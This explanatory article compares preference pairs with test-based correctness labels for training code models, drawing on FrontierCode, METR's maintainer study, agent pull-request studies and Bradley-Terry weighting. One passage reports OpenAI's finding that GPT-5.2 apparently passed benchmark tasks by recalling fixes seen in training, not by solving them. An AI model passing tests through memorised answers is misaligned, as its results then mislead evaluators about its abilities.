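# Training code models on better-or-worse pairs: what comparisons teach that correctness labels do not

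## What a preference pair records and what a correctness label records

Preference-based fine-tuning methods adjust a language model after its initial training. A developer shows the model an input and two possible outputs, one marked better, and trains the model to favour the better one. The approach spread with chat assistants because, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers cannot write a precise formula for what people want from an answer, so they use people's choices between answers as a stand-in.

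Unlike a conversational reply, a program can be run to see whether it works, and most reward signals for code models come from doing that. In *Themis*, a collection of datasets and scoring models for code, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) argue that this reliance on execution limits training to functional correctness. Running tests gives a single output a *correctness label*, which is either pass or fail. A *preference pair* comes from comparing outputs, and is one training sample made of an input, a preferred output and a dispreferred output.

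### Two patches that behave alike

In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark whose tasks and grading criteria come from the maintainers of open-source projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes one task from a C++ repository named jsonschema. The model must add a helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that returns an output stream, a destination to which C++ code sends text with the `<<` operator. The helper must put the prefix `warning:` before each message, ignore the `--verbose` setting, and always print to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages (`std::cerr` in C++). The model must then find every place in the codebase that prints a warning directly and switch it to the helper.

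Warnings that run over several lines are the awkward part. Calling the helper afresh for every line would repeat the prefix each time. One solution is to call it once and chain the remaining lines onto the same stream (the message text here is a placeholder):

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n"
              << "Second line\n"
              << "Third line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, the top model on the benchmark at its release, consistently did something else. It called the helper for the opening line and wrote the rest to `std::cerr` directly:

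```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
std::cerr << "Third line\n";
```

We will call these the chained patch and the split patch. Both print the same text in the same place, so both pass a test that compares standard error with the expected message. More tests of that sort would not distinguish them, because the program's present behaviour is identical. Yet the task's grading criteria require the chained form and treat its absence as a blocker, meaning a fault for which a maintainer would refuse to merge the change.

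The objection to the split patch is that it makes later changes harder. As Lu and colleagues explain, it assumes everywhere it prints a long warning that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` are the same stream. That is true today, but a maintainer might later decide to send warnings to a log file. With the chained patch, the maintainer would only have to change the helper, and whole messages would go to the file. With the split patch, the same change would move only the first line of each long warning, and the rest would still appear in the terminal until someone found and replaced every stray `std::cerr`.

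A determined tester could catch this by substituting a version of the helper that writes somewhere else and checking that every line ends up there. But the tester would have to think of the fault first, which a maintainer reading the two patches side by side doesn't need to do.

### The same case as labels and as a pair

With ordinary tests of the program's output, the correctness labels for the two patches are these:

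```text
chained patch: pass
split patch:   pass
```

A training method can draw from them that both patches work. It cannot draw an order.

For the preference pair, the standard layout has three fields. Cognition grades each patch singly against written criteria and does not publish pairs, so what follows is a reconstruction, but the maintainer's verdict supplies all it needs. In the field names of OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for developers who fine-tune the company's models, and with the contents shortened, the sample looks like this:

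```json
{
  "input": "Add a LOG_WARNING() helper and use it for every warning ...",
  "preferred_output": "... the chained patch ...",
  "non_preferred_output": "... the split patch ..."
}
```

In a real training file, each sample is one line. The `input` field holds the messages before the answer and definitions of any tools the model may call, and each output field holds one assistant message. OpenAI trains only on one-turn conversations in this format, with the two outputs as alternatives for the final message. This restricts training for coding agents, because a pair can compare two finished patches but not the searches, edits and test runs that produced them.

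OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Other providers use the same layout, however. Together AI's *Preference tuning* guide and Microsoft's documentation for the technique both use the same three field names, and Microsoft allows exactly two completions per sample.

A preference pair has no field for the reason behind the ranking. The sample above records that somebody ranked the chained patch higher, but not that they did so because of what would happen if the helper changed. A model trained on this one pair could as easily learn to prefer long statements, or to avoid `std::cerr` where it belongs. Only more pairs that separate those features from the real reason can narrow the possibilities.

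A preference pair doesn't record whether either patch works. It ranks two outputs relative to each other, whereas a correctness label measures one output against a fixed standard. If both patches are broken and a labeller prefers the less broken one, the resulting pair looks just like one in which the preferred patch works. A developer who keeps only the comparisons and discards the test results therefore loses the record of which patches passed.

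Pairs that record only correctness are also easy to make, by matching a patch that passes with one that fails and marking the passing one preferred. Paul and colleagues found that datasets for evaluating reward models had handled code this way, with pairs of valid and buggy Python solutions from a few old collections of programming exercises. Pairing outputs does not by itself add information about readability or design. That information has to come from whoever, or whatever, decided which output was better.

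### Where each kind of record enters training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Preference pairs and correctness labels are used in the later stages, known together as post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the whole sequence for a family of models whose data and code are public. They trained the family's reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning, then on preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and saw gains at each stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows the same order, which it takes from an earlier open recipe, Tülu 3.

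*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs, token by token. It is normally the first step after pretraining and teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in a usable format. For the warning task, a developer would supply the chained patch as the example output. The model would become more likely to write similar patches, but the training data would not include the split patch as an example of what to avoid. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) lists tasks with subjective quality as a poor use of SFT and the quality and style of generated code as a good use of training on pairs.

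*Preference fine-tuning* is any training on preference pairs, and it usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT. The older method uses a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each output a numerical score to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The developer trains the reward model on the pairs, then has the main model generate new outputs and uses reinforcement learning to push it towards those that score well. A reward model can also be used outside training, for instance to pick the best of several patches that a finished model has written. The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

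*Reinforcement learning on test results* keeps the loop of generating and scoring but replaces the learned reward model with a fixed check. It is the last stage in the Olmo and Tülu recipes. For code, the check is a test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team builds such checks in bulk from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. An automated pipeline takes a merged pull request linked to a reported issue and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then restores the repository to its state before the fix and packages it with a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code and pass once the fix is applied. If it doesn't, an agent repairs the script. The model then attempts the task, and its reward depends on whether the script passes or fails.

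For the warning task, that reward would be the same for both patches, so this stage would not move a model from the split form to the chained one. More generally, the Qwen team says unit tests are easy to scale and fairly hard to game, but "cover only a thin layer of intent".

### From a choice to a score

A reward model gives each output a number, whereas a labeller gives only a choice between two outputs. Something has to connect them. The usual link is the *Bradley-Terry model*, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

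**P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B)**, where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the chained patch a score of 2.0 and the split patch 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the chained patch in about 77 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores would give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

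The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both leaves the prediction at 0.77, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own and does not mean "this patch works". The pairs contain no absolute standard, so the scores don't either. Giving each output a single score also forces a consistent ranking: if A is likelier than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A must be likelier than not to beat C. OpenAI asks developers to keep their pairs consistent in the same way, but real labellers' choices may not be, especially when several labellers have different priorities.

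The Bradley-Terry formula is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same idea in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results. The formula's use in AI began with simulated robots in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips. In lecture slides on the method, Lambert illustrates that work with the question of which of two attempts is the better backflip. Most people can answer at a glance, but hardly anyone could write the answer as an equation. Ziegler and colleagues brought learning from comparisons to language models in 2019, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the pairwise formula to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from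 Human Feedback*, the Bradley-Terry model has since become the most common kind of reward model.

### The axes on which two patches can differ

"Better" in a preference pair can mean many things. An *axis* is one kind of quality on which two outputs can differ, and six axes cover most of what code reviewers argue about.

| Axis | The better patch on this axis |
|---|---|
| Correctness | does what the task asks and breaks nothing that worked before |
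| Efficiency | takes less time or memory to run |
| Security | leaves fewer openings for an attacker |
| Readability | is easier for another programmer to follow and maintain |
| Scope | changes only what the task requires |
| Codebase fit | follows the conventions, helpers and structure of the repository it enters |

Correctness, efficiency, security and readability come from the criteria of Paul and colleagues, who treat running time and memory as separate criteria. Scope comes from FrontierCode, and codebase fit comes partly from it. Lu and colleagues group codebase conventions, sound design and readability into one code quality category. They also check whether a patch satisfies the project's build, lint and style rules, which this section counts as codebase fit, and whether the model's own tests capture the intended behaviour, which it counts as correctness.

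Codebase fit deserves its own axis because so much of it is unwritten. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the benchmark's successor, lists reusing existing abstractions and following repository conventions among the constraints that users seldom state and models struggle to respect. Codebase fit can also conflict with readability. The split patch is three plain statements that any C++ programmer can understand immediately. Some reviewers would find it easier to read than one long chain and might well choose it on readability alone. The helper patch ranks first under the maintainer's criterion, but a labeller who had never worked on jsonschema could rank the two the other way round.

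## Deciding whether tests are enough: what passing code still gets wrong

A developer with a test suite can score thousands of patches with little effort, while comparisons take up reviewers' time. The jsonschema patches show that tests can miss a difference a maintainer cares about, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. The most direct evidence is a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examined how maintainers judge patches that have already passed their tests.

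### METR's maintainer study

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. A model receives the text of an issue and the repository from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass tests that failed on the old code and regression tests that check that everything else still works.

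METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. That made the review more lenient than a real one.

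Maintainers' decisions are noisy, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time scores 50%. It doesn't adjust the test scores, because every human patch passes the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected any model patch that failed the tests.

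On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the gaps imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge.

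The size of the gap depends on the 68% baseline. Maintainers who recognised an old human patch would probably be more inclined to accept it, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too wide. But the baseline would have to drop to about 39% for the gap to vanish. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

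The gap appeared in all three repositories, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual's. METR found only weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference in trend was no longer statistically significant when it kept only the models that had led the benchmark at their release.

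METR acknowledges several limits to its study. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after review. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, because the patches were based on historical versions of the repositories. The study covers one benchmark and one setup for running models, and its newest model dates from late 2025. METR therefore does not conclude that models cannot write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The problems persist in newer models, though, as Claude Opus 4.8's split patch on FrontierCode shows.

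### Wrong code that passes, and working code that is badly made

The gap METR found includes two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In some cases, the patch was wrong and the tests did not catch it. Better tests would catch these patches, and correctness would remain the right target. In other cases, the patch worked, but the maintainer would not have wanted it in the project. Only these cases show that correctness is too narrow a target.

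The reasons for refusal included both wrong behaviour and poor code quality. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not properly resolve the issue, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else. The tests missed both kinds of error. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised in its report on the study that many refusals came from functional errors and not from style. That is a fair reading, so the whole 24 points can't be used as an estimate of what comparisons could add.

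Differences between models are better evidence that code quality matters separately from passing tests. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, test scores clearly improved, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, and many more patches passed the tests but failed on code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly on code quality. It had about as many passing patches in the study as GPT-5 (63 and 61), but maintainers rated the two models differently, and METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

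*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists what can still be wrong with a patch that passes: unnecessary complexity, duplicated logic, fragile assumptions, poor exception handling, faults that static analysis can detect and higher resource use. Some of these are nearly bugs. A fragile assumption does no harm until somebody changes the code around it, which was the problem with the split patch. A reviewer may classify such a fault as a correctness problem or a quality problem depending on how far ahead they look.

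Weak tests are common enough to check for first. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks with 731 public tasks. Human reviewers thought the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. Tests in ordinary projects can be even weaker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow code that coding agents wrote and projects merged. For most of those fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show whether the fix worked.

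### Tests that reject valid solutions

Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not request.

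One task, from the Python code checker pylint, was to make diagrams take account of type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description. A patch could produce correct diagrams and still fail at the import. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, described one bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

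Such a test does not measure codebase fit, even indirectly. A maintainer might reasonably prefer a patch that uses an existing helper, but `get_annotation` did not exist until the original developer wrote it, so a model could not have found the name by reading the repository. It could have guessed the name or seen the fix during training. OpenAI found signs of the latter in its GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the model's reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter that the tests required and linked it to a particular Django release.

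The 59.4% figure describes tasks selected because a strong model struggled with them. Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. METR found a smaller problem when it gave maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. METR did not pick those patches at random, though, and it counted rejections of valid patches, whereas OpenAI counted tasks with faulty tests. A faulty test would add to METR's count only if a model wrote a correct solution that the test excluded and the maintainers found that solution good enough to merge.

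OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then retracted the recommendation after its audit led it to estimate that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. For a developer building training data, an over-strict test is worse than a missing one because it marks a good patch as failing. If that patch becomes the rejected output in a pair, training pushes the model away from a valid solution.

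### What happens to agents' pull requests

Reviewers see benchmark patches as the model wrote them. In real projects, people can fix a patch before merging it, and the record of those changes shows what the first version lacked. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code in early 2025 across 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matched set of human pull requests.

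Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 45.1% were revised before merging. Watanabe and colleagues sorted the changes by type, allowing several types per pull request. Bug fixes appeared in 47.7% of the revised pull requests, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) in 27.1%, and style changes in 23.4%. These are about 21%, 12% and 11% of all merged pull requests. In one case, a reviewer found the same start-up logic repeated in several places, which tests of behaviour would not have detected, and moved it into a shared module.

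Human pull requests were revised before merging almost as often, in 41.5% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant, so these revisions don't show that agents are worse than people. Watanabe and colleagues also counted any pull request with more than one commit as revised, which includes cases where the author just kept working. Still, the figures help explain why METR's maintainers looked so much harsher than maintainers of live projects. METR counted a request for changes as a refusal, whereas in a live project the same request often leads to another commit and a merge.

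Studies of rejected pull requests find that quality plays a much smaller role. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares five coding agents with human developers. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) cover agents' work of all kinds. The table gives shares of the rejected agent pull requests in each sample. CI means continuous integration, the automated builds and checks that a project runs on each proposed change.

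| Study | Sample | No reason found | Most common reasons found | Design or complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64.1% | another solution chosen 12.0%, opened only to run checks 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69.0% | another solution chosen 9.2%, inactivity 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% | inactivity 17.3%, agent broke down 7.5%, CI failure 6.9% | no category |
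| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% had no real human review | duplicate 23%, CI or test failure 17% | no category |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 33.1% | technical failure 35.7%, workflow 31.2% | no category |

Based on these numbers, a developer who wants more merged pull requests should first avoid duplicate work and make sure the checks pass. Readability and design rarely come up. The studies agree partly because all except Watanabe and colleagues' use the same collection of agent pull requests, AIDev. A large share of rejections have no recorded reason, so many objections may be missing from the data. A CI failure can come from a style checker as well as a broken test, so even that category is not purely about correctness.

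Rejections are also a poor guide to quality problems, because a maintainer who likes a fix but dislikes its style can tidy it up and merge it instead of rejecting it. Among 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found visible reviewer involvement in 15.4%, commonly concerning missing tests, CI settings or the repository's conventions rather than core functionality. This also makes merge decisions unreliable as training labels.

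Review comments are less affected by this problem, but *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) found that their leading theme was also features and functional correctness, on both accepted and rejected pull requests. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) measured how often comments on agents' pull requests name existing code outside the change, which is closer to codebase fit. Of 92,042 comments, 6.5% did, probably an undercount because the method misses many references. In one, a reviewer pointed out that the project more commonly used a different function, which was already defined in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people, so codebase fit looks like an ordinary part of code review rather than a particular weakness of AI.

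### Building on code that passed

If badly made code matters, it should cause trouble later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a framework called CodeThread. They took benchmark tasks, removed the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent write new ones. They kept the cases where the agent's version passed the existing tests but did not already solve the benchmark's original issue. The agent then attempted that issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human original.

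The experiment covered four models and four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer issues when it built on agent code than when it built on human code. It solved more in three combinations and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so chance accounts for some of the differences, but chance alone should favour neither condition. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64.3% of those the successful attempt had started from human code.

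Patel and colleagues found that when the agent's code validated input or handled errors differently from the human code, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, the agent's code might return an empty default where the human code would raise an error. The complexity of the inherited code did not predict which attempt would fail on any of four standard measures, which count the paths through a function, the nesting of its control structures, its operators and operands, and its statements. The full statistical model explained only a small part of the outcome.

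This result weakens a simple argument for training on quality, namely that agents write messy code and messy code is hard to build on. The clearest cause Patel and colleagues found is closer to wrong behaviour that the tests missed, much of which a stricter test could catch. Borg, Hagatulah and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, report that a different measure, CodeHealth, does track how well AI tools handle a piece of code. CodeHealth is a commercial product of CodeScene, which describes the study as its own, so the company has an interest in the finding.

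CodeThread leaves codebase fit largely untested. None of its four measures detects whether a patch reuses an existing helper, and the chained and split patches would score much the same on all of them. It also measures the work an agent does to make one further change, not the work a human does to maintain the project for years. But it does rule out relying on a complexity score as an easy substitute for a reviewer.

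### A trial on passing outputs

None of these studies can settle the matter for a particular model, test suite and set of repositories. A small trial can, and it needs no training:

1. Choose about 50 tasks typical of the work the model will do, and have it write several patches for each.
2. Run the tests and keep two passing patches per task, choosing pairs that are not near-copies.
3. Have two reviewers who know the repository look for wrong behaviour in each patch. Set aside any pair in which they find some.
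4. Show them the remaining pairs in random order, without saying where the patches came from. Let them answer "no real difference", and ask for a reason whenever they choose one.

Suppose the reviewers find wrong behaviour in 12 of 50 pairs. Because that is nearly a quarter of the sample, the developer should improve the tests before doing anything else. Of the other 38 pairs, suppose at least one reviewer sees no real difference in 20, and both choose a patch in 18. If they choose the same patch in 15 of those 18, the preference is probably real, since two people choosing at random would agree that often less than 1% of the time. If they agree in only nine or ten, the patches may still differ, but these reviewers do not share a view of which is better. If nearly all the pairs show no real difference, the tests are enough for this kind of work.

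Reviewers' reasons matter as much as the count. If they mostly object to formatting or unused imports, an automatic style checker will fix the problem more cheaply. If they cite conventions that somebody could write down, the developer should add those to the model's instructions and repeat the trial, as Watanabe and colleagues recommend. This may not help, since in research that Farrag surveys, adding an instruction file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others. The case for collecting comparisons rests on any differences that remain after these steps and are important enough for a maintainer to ask for changes.

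## How one comparison can carry several kinds of quality

Reviewers in a trial like this give one answer per pair, though they may have considered readability, codebase fit and scope before choosing. We can use the Bradley-Terry formula to show how that answer reflects all three if we add a rule for combining a patch's qualities into a single score.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Give the patch a value on each axis, multiply each value by a weight for how much that axis matters, and add up the results:

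**score = w₁ × readability + w₂ × codebase fit + w₃ × scope**

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so we can subtract axis by axis:

**P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁ × readability difference + w₂ × fit difference + w₃ × scope difference)**

Each difference is A's value minus B's. Reward models work in a way close to this sum, though reviewers don't do it in their heads. A typical reward model turns an output into a long list of numbers, and its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Those numbers don't correspond neatly to axes such as readability. Still, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias point out in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), assuming a weighted sum rules nothing out if the features can be anything.

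### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer's weights are 1 for readability, 1.5 for codebase fit and 0.5 for scope, and each patch has a value between 0 and 1 on each axis:

| Axis | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | A − B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Codebase fit | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Scope | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Patch B is easier to read, but patch A fits the codebase better by enough to give it the higher score, 2.35 to 1.55. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that the reviewer will prefer A about 69% of the time.

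Both patches pass the tests. If we added correctness as a fourth axis, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the difference between the patches would be 1 − 1 = 0, which adds nothing to the comparison at any weight. A model therefore can't learn anything about the choice between A and B from the correctness labels, and it can't learn from this pair how much the reviewer values correctness.

Anything else the two patches share cancels out in the same way. A hard task or ugly surrounding code lowers both scores equally, so the difference stays at 0.8. A reviewer comparing the patches doesn't have to decide how much to allow for any of that.

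### Recovering the weights from many pairs

A developer doesn't know the weights in advance, and most reviewers couldn't state theirs. But the developer can work them out from choices by running the formula backwards. Suppose many reviewers with the same weights compare A and B, and 69% choose A. That share corresponds to a total difference of 0.8, so the weights must satisfy −0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.2w₃ = 0.8. Many sets of weights do. Two more pairs with different trade-offs narrow them down to one:

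| Pair | Readability difference | Fit difference | Scope difference | Share choosing the first patch | Total difference implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 69.0% | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 55.0% | 0.2 |
| E and F | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 52.5% | 0.1 |

Only the weights 1, 1.5 and 0.5 fit all three rows.

In real datasets, most pairs get only one verdict or a few. The standard tool for this case is logistic regression, which takes the differences between the two outputs as inputs and the labeller's choice as the outcome. It finds the weights on those differences that make the whole set of choices most probable.

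Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) applied this method to chat answers in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They took 20,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets and had a language model score every answer on 13 qualities, such as relevance, readability and factual accuracy. They added length as a feature, subtracted one answer's scores from the other's, and fitted the weights. They used the result to pick the best of 16 answers from a small model, then asked Claude 2 whether the pick was better than a random answer. The pick won 74% of the time on the first dataset, compared with 59% for an ordinary reward model built on the same underlying model. On the second dataset, the figures were 58% and 56%, too close to tell apart. For chat, a weighted sum of 14 features can therefore predict people's choices at least as usefully as a much more flexible model.

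The labellers behind those datasets never named or scored the 13 qualities. Someone still had to choose and measure them, and a quality that isn't on the list can't get a weight. A reward model avoids this step by learning its own features from the text, but then the developer can no longer see how much weight each quality has.

If the developer can read the weights, they show how much of one quality the reviewer would trade for another. With weights of 1.5 for codebase fit and 1 for readability, the reviewer would give up 0.15 of readability to gain 0.1 of codebase fit. The weights depend on the units, so a developer who scored readability out of 10 instead of 1 would get a weight ten times smaller for the same preference. Go and colleagues avoid this problem by putting all their features on a common scale before fitting.

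The overall size of the weights reflects how consistent the choices are. Doubling all three in our example does not change the exchange rates, but it raises A's chance of winning from 69% to 83%. People are fairly inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chat answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. As the formula predicts, they were more consistent when they had first called one answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The formula also assumes that all labellers share the same weights. If they don't, the regression returns a blend of their weights.

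### What the choices leave open

A pair doesn't record why the reviewer chose one side, so the regression can give weight to the wrong axis until other pairs correct it. Suppose every weight starts at zero and the only data is that a reviewer chose A over B. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between A and B on that axis. The weight on codebase fit rises three times as much as the weight on scope, and the weight on readability falls. This happens even if the reviewer chose A purely for its scope and cares a lot about readability.

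One choice can carry several kinds of quality, because people often have more than one reason for it. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of this in *DSArena*. They ran a website where people submitted data-analysis tasks and voted between two AI-written reports without knowing which models had written them. Voters could tick reasons for their choice, and they did in 1,751 of 2,038 votes. They ticked "more complete" in 60.9% of these, "more accurate" in 48.5% and "better charts" in 31.8%. The shares for all the named reasons add up to about 194%, so votes with reasons had about two on average.

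Once the developer has reliable weights, they can use the last column of our first table to estimate what drove a particular choice. In that column, codebase fit contributes 0.9 of A's lead. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applies this method to language models' choices, but treats the result as a reconstruction of the reason, not direct access to it.

Axes that always move together are a harder problem, because more data doesn't help. Suppose that in every pair the patch with better codebase fit is also more readable, by the same amount. The choices then depend only on the sum of the two weights, which is 2.5. Weights of 1 and 1.5 fit the data perfectly, and so do weights of 2.5 for readability and 0 for codebase fit. The two sets give different predictions only when patches differ by unequal amounts on the two axes, as A and B do. With the second set, the total difference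 is −0.4, so the model predicts that reviewers will choose B 60% of the time.

In real data, axes usually overlap only partly. Sun and colleagues measured nine features of each report and of the run that produced it. Tested one at a time, controlling for which models were competing, all nine were associated with winning. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in tool calls multiplied the odds of winning by 1.48. When they put all nine into one regression, the multiplier for tool calls fell to 1.08, while the multiplier for charts and other figures rose from 1.51 to 1.68. They conclude that the apparent preference for more steps came mostly from features that accompanied those steps. But the 95% interval for tool calls ran from 0.74 to 1.55, so the votes are compatible with a real preference in either direction. A regression can also move weight from one feature to another that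 is closely correlated with it, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) warns.

A related risk is that ratings may reflect a feature nobody thought to ask about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings of chat answers, but the accompanying survey of their priorities had left it out.

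Splitting the score into axes doesn't give it an absolute meaning either, so the better of two bad patches still wins the comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) dealt with the worst cases in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset of human judgements on chat answers, by letting annotators mark both answers as invalid and then leaving those verdicts out. Their best reward model's scores still had no set range and ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark.

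One way to get a fixed point is to include an option that always scores zero, as Aouad and colleagues do in their mathematical model. For code, that option could be leaving the repository unchanged. A positive score would then mean that reviewers usually prefer the patch to no change.

Finally, a weighted sum lets strength in some qualities make up for weakness in another. If a security hole lowers a patch's score by 2 points, the insecure patch still wins when it beats a secure one by more than 2 points on the other qualities. A developer could raise the penalty to 10, which the three axes in our example could never offset because they add up to at most 3, but the features inside a reward model have no such maximum. A large weight also doesn't create a threshold. Raising security from 0.9 to 1.0 would add as much to the score as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5, even if 0.5 is the minimum acceptable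 level.

It is safer to check hard requirements separately. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes annotators first checking each answer alone against basic constraints, such as safety and factual grounding, and then comparing answers side by side. For code, this means running the tests and security checks first, then comparing only the patches that pass.

### What the verdict adds and what the format adds

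The weighted sum doesn't depend on showing two patches side by side. If the reviewer gave each patch an overall rating using the same weights, A would get 2.35 and B 1.55, and subtracting them would give the same 0.8. Conversely, pairs made from test results have the right format but carry only correctness. The format and the basis for the judgement are separate choices:

| | Judged by running tests | Judged by a reviewer's overall verdict |
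|---|---|---|
| One patch at a time | Correctness label | Overall rating, such as 1 to 5 |
| Two patches together | Pair that carries only correctness | Pair that carries every axis the reviewer weighed |

The extra kinds of quality come from asking reviewers for an overall verdict, as in the right-hand column. A developer could instead ask about only one kind of quality, and the resulting pairs would then carry information about only that kind.

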